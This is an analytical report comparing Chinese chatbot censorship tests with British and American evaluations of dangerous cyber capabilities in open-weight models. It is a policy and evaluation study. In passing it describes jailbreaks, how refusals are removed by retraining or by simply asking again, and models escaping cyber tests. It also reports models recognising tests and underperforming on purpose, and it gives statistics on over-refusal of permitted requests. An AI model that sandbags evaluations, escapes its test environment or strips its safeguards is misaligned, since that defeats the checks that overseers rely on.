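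Safety training teaches a model which subjects to avoid and what to write instead. DeepSeek's R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on which R1 skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. Of these replies, 97.3% were official phrasing and only 2.7% were refusals, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of them. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 stated that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

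Filters work from outside the model, so they can leave an error message, a blank reply or an answer that disappears midway. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished when it reached the letters "Liu", apparently the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, the Peace Prize winner who died in detention. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive prompts, probably because a filter had stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

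Other traces are ambiguous. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. The model may have lacked information about Liu, or its training may have discouraged the true answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the politician in question.

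A model's written reasoning can help show whether the model lacks information or suppresses it. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). Twelve prompts (1.9%) produced an error or a blank. In another 72 cases (11%), the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none of them, so the model had material on the subject and left it out.

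Qiu and colleagues found no such cases among 20 topics unrelated to China, but 20 topics are too few to prove much. If the true rate were 11%, a sample of that size would still contain no cases about one time in ten. The 11% probably also underestimates political influence, because an answer that recites the official position on Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan" and so isn't counted.

### Compliance in downloadable models

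Because the Chinese pass mark applies to raw output, a company has a reason to train the model itself to comply instead of relying on an output filter. A filter stays on the company's servers, but if the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the trained behaviour, including firms abroad that are unaware of the standard.

Safety training of this kind also needs few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's stock replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten added examples, the rate was 82%, but it rose to 98.5% when all ten contained the same refusal sentence. A stock refusal is therefore the easiest way for a company to pass a test that requires its model to refuse 95% of certain questions.

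The clearest evidence that these restrictions are in the weights comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that ran R1 without DeepSeek's filters. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help.

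DeepSeek-V3, R1's general-purpose relative, censors much less. Naseh and colleagues sent it their 10,030 prompts on Microsoft's servers, and it gave censored answers to only 13% of them. They had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the contrast. But R1 also censored heavily on a separate set of new questions, giving censored answers more than 90% of the time in 86 of 96 categories.

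The restrictions also do not automatically pass from one model to the next. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's answers, and none of them gave censored replies to more than 0.3% of the same prompts. These rates hardly suggest that censorship transfers to such models, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues as evidence that it does. A skilled enough company can also remove the restrictions. Perplexity, an American firm, retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored subjects, and its version gave none of the stock replies or refusals.

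None of these studies sent the same prompts to DeepSeek's own service and to a downloaded copy, which would show how much the service's filters add to the model's own censorship. Qiu and colleagues tested the hosted R1 and Naseh and colleagues studied the version for local use, but their prompts and definitions of censorship differed too much for the results to be compared.

### Chinese and foreign models on the same questions

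Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Its 145 questions about Chinese politics came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. Pan and Xu asked each model every question 100 times through an API. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Apart from DeepSeek and GPT-4o, all the models dated from 2023.

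*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and changed only one detail at a time. Its prompts asked for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as organising a petition about the minimum wage, or with research and writing that the user would do alone. It set the same request in Chinese cities, foreign cities and invented towns. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

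| Refusals of English prompts | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so a general reluctance to help can't explain the 62-point gap between the first two columns for the Chinese models. But the American models also show a gap of 23 points, even though they don't need Beijing's approval to launch. The difference of 39 points is specific to the Chinese group.

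The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests for criticism. Across all three settings, they refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests for critical research or writing that involved nobody else. Loyalty to the Party therefore doesn't fully explain the refusals. An older study of Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

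Broad comparisons between the two countries are less reliable. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, about 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

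American models also refuse to criticise some governments more often than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, nine of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country. A fair test would therefore compare a Chinese model with a range of foreign models, since comparing it with only one could make the gap look much larger or smaller.

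### Refusals, omissions and false statements

A single failure rate can combine very different answers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots with ten false claims that favoured China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%, according to Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%.

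If the remaining failures were repetitions of the false claim, the Chinese chatbots repeated it about 29% of the time and the Western ones 23.5%. Refusals would then account for roughly four-fifths of the gap in failure rates. An earlier NewsGuard audit found that five Chinese chatbots repeated the claim more often, 40% of the time in English and 42% in Mandarin. They gave no answer 20% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin.

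In Pan and Xu's results, the Chinese and American models also differ more on refusals than on accuracy. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% of the American models', so the best Chinese models were within the American range. DeepSeek had the highest rate. In the inaccurate answers, models invented facts, disputed the question or left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model did not mention the "great firewall" and wrote that the government managed the internet according to law.

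Reporters Without Borders tested three chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found that they censored answers in different ways. DeepSeek refused most often, but it did so plainly. Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers, some of them false or misleading, and Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". Asked about the hundreds of children who got lead poisoning from contaminated food in July 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the government was already investigating, and it gave only vague replies to follow-up questions about who was responsible. Reporters Without Borders gave no rates and tested no foreign models, so its examples show what forms censorship takes but not how common each one is.

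*Guided Intelligence*, a study from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies linked to China. It found similar steering well outside the best-known taboo topics, in answers about religion and culture.

Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice when an answer leaves something out. The Chinese tests do little to discourage such answers, because an evasive reply contains no forbidden content and may not count as a refusal.

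### Refusals of questions that the rules allow

None of the studies described here directly tests the Chinese standard's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions, because none uses the questions that companies write for that test. Pan and Xu found that models refused 10% to 60% of their questions. These rates do not in themselves show a violation, since many of the questions were about dissidents and protests, and a Chinese company may well include such questions in its bank of questions to refuse.

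Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions are closer to the kind the limit is meant to protect. These cover subjects such as regulations and top leaders, which people in China can discuss publicly or look up on Baidu. The Chinese models refused these much less often. The limit may be working, but companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such refusals, because a chatbot that refuses harmless questions loses users. The models still refused some harmless questions. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

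The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could pass the refusal test and still be far too cautious. The Chinese models refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign countries, while the American models refused none. Yet something like a lawful petition in Lyon poses little threat to the Chinese state. Companies don't have to include such requests in their own test questions, so refusing them may not affect their scores.

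A limit on refusals may also encourage evasion. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the task without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. In English, 2% did. This difference would fit with companies having trained their models to avoid plain refusals in the language of most test questions. However, Liu and colleagues did not study the companies' training, and Chinese texts about politics may contain more such replies for models to imitate.

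### Other languages and unrelated tasks

Restrictions on political answers can spread to languages that few people in China use. Naseh and colleagues translated their English prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% only because of how they chose the prompts. Reporters Without Borders also got nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

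Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking behaved differently, agreeing with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. An earlier test of DeepSeek V3.1, which is not directly comparable, found 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A user who switches to English may therefore get a freer answer from one Chinese model but not from another.

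Training a model to censor one subject can also change how it answers questions about others. When Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to the small Qwen model's training, it began to censor other Chinese topics and skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its scores on standard tests barely fell. With 30 added examples, it solved 81.2% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% without them, a difference that chance could explain.

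CrowdStrike found what may be a more serious side effect. It gave 50 programming tasks to R1, with and without irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. Without them, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The increase was about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

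The Tibet result is weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and collected 250 programs for each. With samples of that size, chance can easily produce a difference of seven points, and about six of the combinations would look significant at the 5% level even if none had any effect. An automated judge scored the programs and agreed with a human examiner in 91% of 85 cases. But CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several details, including mentions of Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs, and random errors would be unlikely to fall only on subjects the Party considers sensitive.

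CrowdStrike suggests that training in the Party's values may have taught DeepSeek's model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, so that it behaved badly in general when they appeared. It doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write unsafe code. Another of its results complicates this explanation. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects on code, yet Naseh and colleagues found the same model censored only 0.15% of their prompts. If both results are right, a model can show almost no visible censorship and still have the side effect. Using a question bank to check for forbidden sentences would detect neither the flawed code nor its cause.

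### What could cause the difference

The tests, the law behind them, the training data and the companies' own caution could each produce some of these results. These causes also overlap, since a company may be cautious because it expects to be tested, and the tests exist to enforce the law.

The training data probably explain much of the official phrasing. Osmonbekov reports that the American models Claude Opus and GPT-4o gave a more favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88.2% and 84% of the time, respectively. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 leading chatbots in another NewsGuard audit repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. But training data seem a poor explanation for refusals. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions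 in Chinese, and text from the web is unlikely to teach R1 to plan a program for Falun Gong and then refuse to write it.

Pan and Xu offer two more arguments against training data as the main cause. First, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Second, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive questions. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because censorship has removed information from the training data on the same subjects that companies have reason to make their models avoid. A model with gaps in its knowledge and a model trained to stay silent would both do worse on the sensitive questions.

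Caution fits some of the evidence well. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. Doubao refused some of these tasks, but the other three models recognised 95.2% of the harmless criticism as not mobilising anyone. Yet the Chinese models as a group refused to fulfil 42% of such requests. Companies may have made their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer is worse for them than an unnecessary refusal. General safety training could also make models wary of anything that sounds political. Russian chatbots, which don't need Chinese approval, also refused very often when *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested them in Russian.

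A comparison over time could do more to separate these causes. A researcher would measure one company's refusals before and after a rule took effect and subtract the change in foreign models over the same period:

effect = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*F*₂ − *F*₁)

The estimated effect is the rise in the Chinese company's refusal rate between the two dates minus the rise in the foreign models' rate. If the company's rate rose from 10% to 35% and the foreign rate from 1% to 3%, the estimated effect would be 23 percentage points. Published weights don't change, so researchers could still test old models today.

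Pan and Xu come closest to measuring the tests' effect. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the Interim Measures of August 2023 and refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the later Chinese models. But the later models came from other companies, and ChatGLM may have refused less because it came from a university. Even a clean comparison of models from before and after August 2023 could not separate the effect of the law from that of the official tests. The first pass marks were published in February 2024, but officials had already approved 64 services by then, so a comparison around that date would show only the effect of publishing the marks. The removal of companion features in the summer of 2026 is easier to date, but it was a response to a new rule about products, not to a test of answers.

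| Comparison | What it could separate | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company's models before and after a new rule | The rule from older differences between companies | Pan and Xu's early ChatGLM, compared with other companies' models |
| A filed and an unfiled version of one model | The filing process from the training data | Differences between Chinese models aimed at home and foreign users |
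| A downloaded model and the same model on the company's service | Training from filters | Separate studies of R1, with different prompts |
| A model before and after safety training | Training data from safety training | The Llama and Qwen experiments, which changed one of the two |
| Companies that narrowly passed and narrowly failed | The test from the law | Scores that companies and officials keep private |

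The second comparison would be especially useful because a company could file one version for the Chinese public and release another abroad without filing it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international users. Domestic rules may have contributed to this difference, but the models also differ in their customers and probably in their training data.

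DeepSeek's models give some idea of how much discretion the tests leave to the company. V3 and R1 came out about a month apart, under the same law, and share one entry in the filing register. Yet V3 answered most of the prompts on which R1 gave stock replies. If both versions went through the official test, they passed despite handling the same political questions very differently.

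## Whether the same system could detect dangerous capabilities

The Chinese tests sample a chatbot's answers to questions. To find a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, a tester has to find out the most the model can do for a skilled, persistent user. The access and legal authority behind the Chinese tests would help with that, but the tests themselves would help much less, because a model could pass all of them and still be able to write working attack software.

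### What a refusal leaves unmeasured

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model with published weights, shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. In one test, the US institute sent the model 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around safety training. In another test, the institute gave it ten tasks that each required building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model could run commands and read the results for up to 300 messages. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and the model never refused.

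A question bank in the Chinese style would contain something like the 30 requests, so it would have made the model look much safer than it was. Let *c* be the chance that a model attempts a harmful task, and *s* the chance that it succeeds when it tries. A tester who looks only at the outcome sees

observed success = *c* × *s*.

Suppose one model attempts 2% of the tasks that test for a dangerous capability and succeeds at 60% of those, while another attempts all of them and succeeds at 1.2%. Both have an observed success rate of 1.2%. If someone removes the safeguards so that both models attempt every task, the first model's rate rises to 60% and the second's stays at 1.2%. A refusal is therefore evidence about how often a model attempts these tasks (*c*), but not about how often it succeeds when it does (*s*).

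Testers measure *s* through elicitation, which means getting a model to do the most it can. CAISI measured the capabilities of the American models with their outer filters off, then measured safeguards on the public versions. All the models kept the refusals from their safety training, so even the capability scores may be too low.

The British institute, UK AISI, describes its method in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers used 70 short tasks, the easiest within reach of a data analyst and the hardest meant for people with over ten years in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Chinese standard, which tests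 models with one question and one answer at a time, includes nothing comparable.

Averages also matter less for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one success and can keep trying. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a content test, one bad output in ten is just low enough to pass. If the true chance of completing the attack is 10% and attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but an attacker who makes 30 will succeed at least once 96% of the time.

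### Why a model can become more capable after release

People can improve a model's performance long after its developer has stopped working on it, sometimes just by writing a better prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out the answers. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

Tools matter more for dangerous tasks. A model that only writes text can describe an attack, but it may be able to carry one out if somebody connects it to software that runs its commands, shows it the errors and lets it try again. Developers keep improving this software, so a model that failed a task in January might manage it in June with the same weights.

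A higher token limit can also help, but only up to a point. UK AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated network up to step 11, then stalled. When the institute raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones as before. The comparison between models therefore seems fairly robust, even if the absolute scores depend on the token limit.

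Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Perplexity did this to remove R1's political restrictions, and others could use the same method to remove refusals about malware or to add specialist knowledge. No regulator could test every modified version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that over 100,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen.

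UK AISI admits that its results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because its staff did not tune their methods to each model. A capability score is best read as showing that a model could do at least this much with the tools and budget used at the time of the test.

Checks on a service miss most of this growth. The CAC can make DeepSeek add a filter to its app or take the app offline, but it can't do either to a copy on somebody else's server. UK AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards everywhere or withdraw the model. A released copy initially keeps the refusals it learned in safety training, but these hardly hindered the testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*,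 Hall sees this as a problem for American policy too, because that policy relies on safeguards that developers control.

Open weights also have defensive uses. Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and adapt the models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But a state that wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left 11 days for testing. The British and American institutes published their first results on the seventh day, but they had no power to delay the weights' release.

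### Which parts of the content test carry over

China's system was built for forbidden sentences, and some parts suit other dangers better than others.

| Part of the Chinese system | Use against dangerous capabilities | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filing before launch | Gives officials access in time to act | A duty that depends on a model's abilities |
| Power to delay or suspend a service | Works for services | Power over the publication of weights |
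| Test accounts without moderation | Removes the outer filters | Tools, long tasks and large budgets |
| Weekly and monthly updates | Suits new jailbreaks and attack methods | Scores that stay comparable |
| Questions to refuse | Tests safeguards only | Questions about weapons and malware, and a stricter mark |
| Questions to answer | Tests safeguards only, by penalising over-refusal | Legitimate questions from biologists and security staff |
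| Scoring by keywords, classifiers and reviewers | Tests safeguards only | Experts who can tell whether an answer would work |
| The 90% pass mark | None | Thresholds for each dangerous ability |

The duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion. A model that its developer uses only internally falls outside it, and a coding agent sold only to other businesses may too. Either could be much better at hacking than a popular chatbot. A law about dangerous capabilities would need a different trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training (which the EU uses) or a score on a short screening test.

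The unmoderated accounts that Chinese companies give officials are useful for measuring capabilities. They remove the filters but leave the trained refusals in place, which is roughly how CAISI tested the capabilities of the American models. The CAC gets this access as part of the filing, while CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation. But an official typing into a chat window can't run a 32-step attack. The testers' software has to exchange thousands of messages with the model, and the way a company hosts its model can prevent that, which is why UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3.

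Regulators could reuse the refusal test fairly quickly by writing a few hundred questions about weapons and malware, but they would need a much stricter pass mark than 95%. To be 95% confident that a model wrongly answers fewer than one such question in 1,000, a tester needs to ask about 3,000 without a failure. Scoring would also be harder, because a model may comply with a jailbroken request and write something useless. CAISI therefore measured how much relevant detail each answer contained as well as whether the model complied, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But CAISI's biology test doesn't check whether answers are right, which would take a specialist, so a confidently written recipe that would never work counts as help.

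For some dangers, even a specialist's reading is not enough. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how many in each complete a task. The uplift is

*u* = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

If 10% of people succeed at a task without the model and 20% succeed with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can't repeat a trial that large every month. Even leading developers don't always run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised one of its three highest-rated companies for omitting one from its latest round of risk assessment.

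Running capability tests can also be dangerous. Models have broken out of cybersecurity tests into real systems, whereas a bad answer to a question about Taiwan harms nobody outside the test. TC260, the standards committee behind TC260-003, describes this kind of incident in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Testers therefore need isolated networks and people to monitor them. They also have to keep the tasks secret, because stolen weapons questions with good answers could give a criminal instructions, while stolen political questions would only help a company cheat.

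Frequent updating creates the problem of comparing scores from different tests, and here the capability testers have a better method than the Chinese standard. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap, so a tester can retire old tasks and still follow the trend. For its overall chart, the institute used results from 35 models on 15 sets of tasks.

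On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.2. Digital Today, reporting on an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, says a 200-point lead makes a task three times more likely to be solved. The lead does roughly triple the odds, but it would raise a 50% probability of success only to 76%. The method also reduces a model to one number, which can hide an unusual strength, just as the Chinese qualified rate can hide a weak subject.

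### A monitoring schedule

A regulator with the CAC's powers and the institutes' methods could combine fixed dates with triggers, along these lines:

| Trigger | Test | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Full capability test with filters off, then safeguard test with filters on | Delay the launch |
| Plan to publish weights | Full capability test after testers have tried to train the refusals away | Delay publication |
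| Change to the model, its tools or its filters | Short set of automatically scored tasks, and a full test if the result moves more than usual | Require a repair or switch off a feature |
| Each month | New questions and jailbreaks | Require a repair |
| Every six months, or when much better agent software appears | Capability test of the same model with the new tools | Tighten filters and warn defenders |
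| A closed model reaches a new level of danger | More frequent tests of the best open models | Warn hospitals, banks and network operators |
| Serious incident | Reconstruction from logs and stored versions | Suspend the service |

Testing closed models can give early warning of abilities that open models may soon have. UK AISI found that the open models it tested were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. A government that finds a new ability in a closed model could use that time to get vulnerable organisations to repair their systems. Once a model's weights are published, such repairs are often the only useful response.

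Computing would cost little. One run on the simulated network with the full budget of 100 million tokens cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Even at $85 a run, testing each of China's 1,245 filed services ten times would cost about $1.1 million, and most of those services are probably too weak to need the test. The larger expense is paying people who can build such networks and work out why a model stalled.

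The schedule would still miss models that companies never release, privately retrained copies, and abilities that nobody thought to list. An attacker might also combine several models that each stay below the threshold.

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it. TC260 mentions models that did this and hid what they had done. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models within a few months. A tester can compare a suspiciously low score with the model's results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but a model that underperforms consistently would be hard to catch.

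Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. The simulated network has no defenders, and nothing happens when the model sets off an alarm, so a model that completes the test might fail against a well-protected company.

### What China has done about extreme risks

Chinese standards mentioned extreme risks early but never included a test for them. In TC260-003, the Standardization Administration of China told companies in February 2024 to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise notes that the main text gave no further details and that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the passage. This changed no company's score, because neither the 31 risks nor the question tests depended on the passage, so the deletion is better evidence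 of the drafters' priorities than of safety in practice.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of official guidelines from 2025, warned that people could lose control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China Daily summarises the reasoning: developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. The Carnegie Endowment sees this warning as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks than before.

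TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. It warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models, and that nobody can then repair all the copies. It also says that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks. The British institute raises much the same concerns.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, still expects it to matter because regulators can measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies used TC260-003 in their filings despite its low rank.

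央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports two experts' rather different accounts of the testing behind the framework. Li Yangchun, of a Chinese institute for cyberspace research, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the central cyberspace authority, said that routine professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Wang's remark deserves more weight, since officials have little reason to invent a gap in their own system. But even Wang's list of missing tests doesn't include measuring what a model could do without safeguards.

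The same limit seems to apply to a benchmark that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will test 31 risks in five categories. The chatbot standard has the same numbers, so the list of risks is probably the same. Automated stress tests and jailbreaks would make the benchmark a tougher test of safeguards, but none of the six subjects is the ability to help with an attack or a weapon.

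Another research institute under that ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has gone further. In February 2026 it released a second version of its safety benchmark, with much more attention to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT has updated its tests regularly since 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. CAICT's testing looks like the most promising official starting point in China, although a company doesn't appear to lose its filing over a poor result.

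China has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese experts designed it to take part in international discussions of frontier risks while fitting into domestic politics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the World Internet Conference, a Chinese organisation with close ties to the CAC, has proposed shared testing platforms and emergency rules for halting a model's deployment. These are plans for international cooperation, and neither body is known to test released models regularly.

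The closest thing in China to continuous monitoring of dangerous capabilities is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation outside the government. Concordia AI can publish its findings but can't delay a model's launch. According to an August 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China*, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

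Companies publish little that would fill the gap. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese releases and found a published safety result for the specific model in only 31 cases (3.6%). It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to China Economic Review. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

The filing procedure practically guarantees that companies ran content tests on the chatbots they launched in China, even if they published no results. It gives much less reason to assume that anyone measured dangerous capabilities, because the standard doesn't require it. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. According to CAISI, Z.ai published scores for the model's coding skill but none for cyber capabilities or safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at the US companies Meta and xAI.

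### What the British and American institutes found

The institutes have shown that a government can measure a released model's capabilities within weeks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. Its staff downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. They needed no permission, and Z.ai could not watch the tests. The institute's questions about safeguards were private, but most of its capability tests were public, so Z.ai could have seen those tasks in advance. Z.ai's own service might also refuse more requests than the copy CAISI tested.

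The two institutes' main results on cyberattacks were:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building exploits | 21.4%, later 24% | 32% | 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

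The exploit tasks come from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 has two scores because the joint report gave it a higher score than the first report had two weeks earlier. Neither report explains the difference, which could come from chance or a change in the setup.

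UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The model can fairly be called dangerous even though it was far behind the best American models.

The lag depends on what the tester measures. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models released four months earlier on the short cyber tasks, and comparable to one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI also rated the model's cyber abilities level with Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a gap of about eight months across five subjects, according to Digital Today.

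In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the British institute had seen. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched these two between August and November. The institute warned against that prediction, and Kimi K3 was still well below their level in July.

The evidence about biology is more limited. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. This result concerns safeguards and doesn't establish whether any of the models could help somebody make a weapon.

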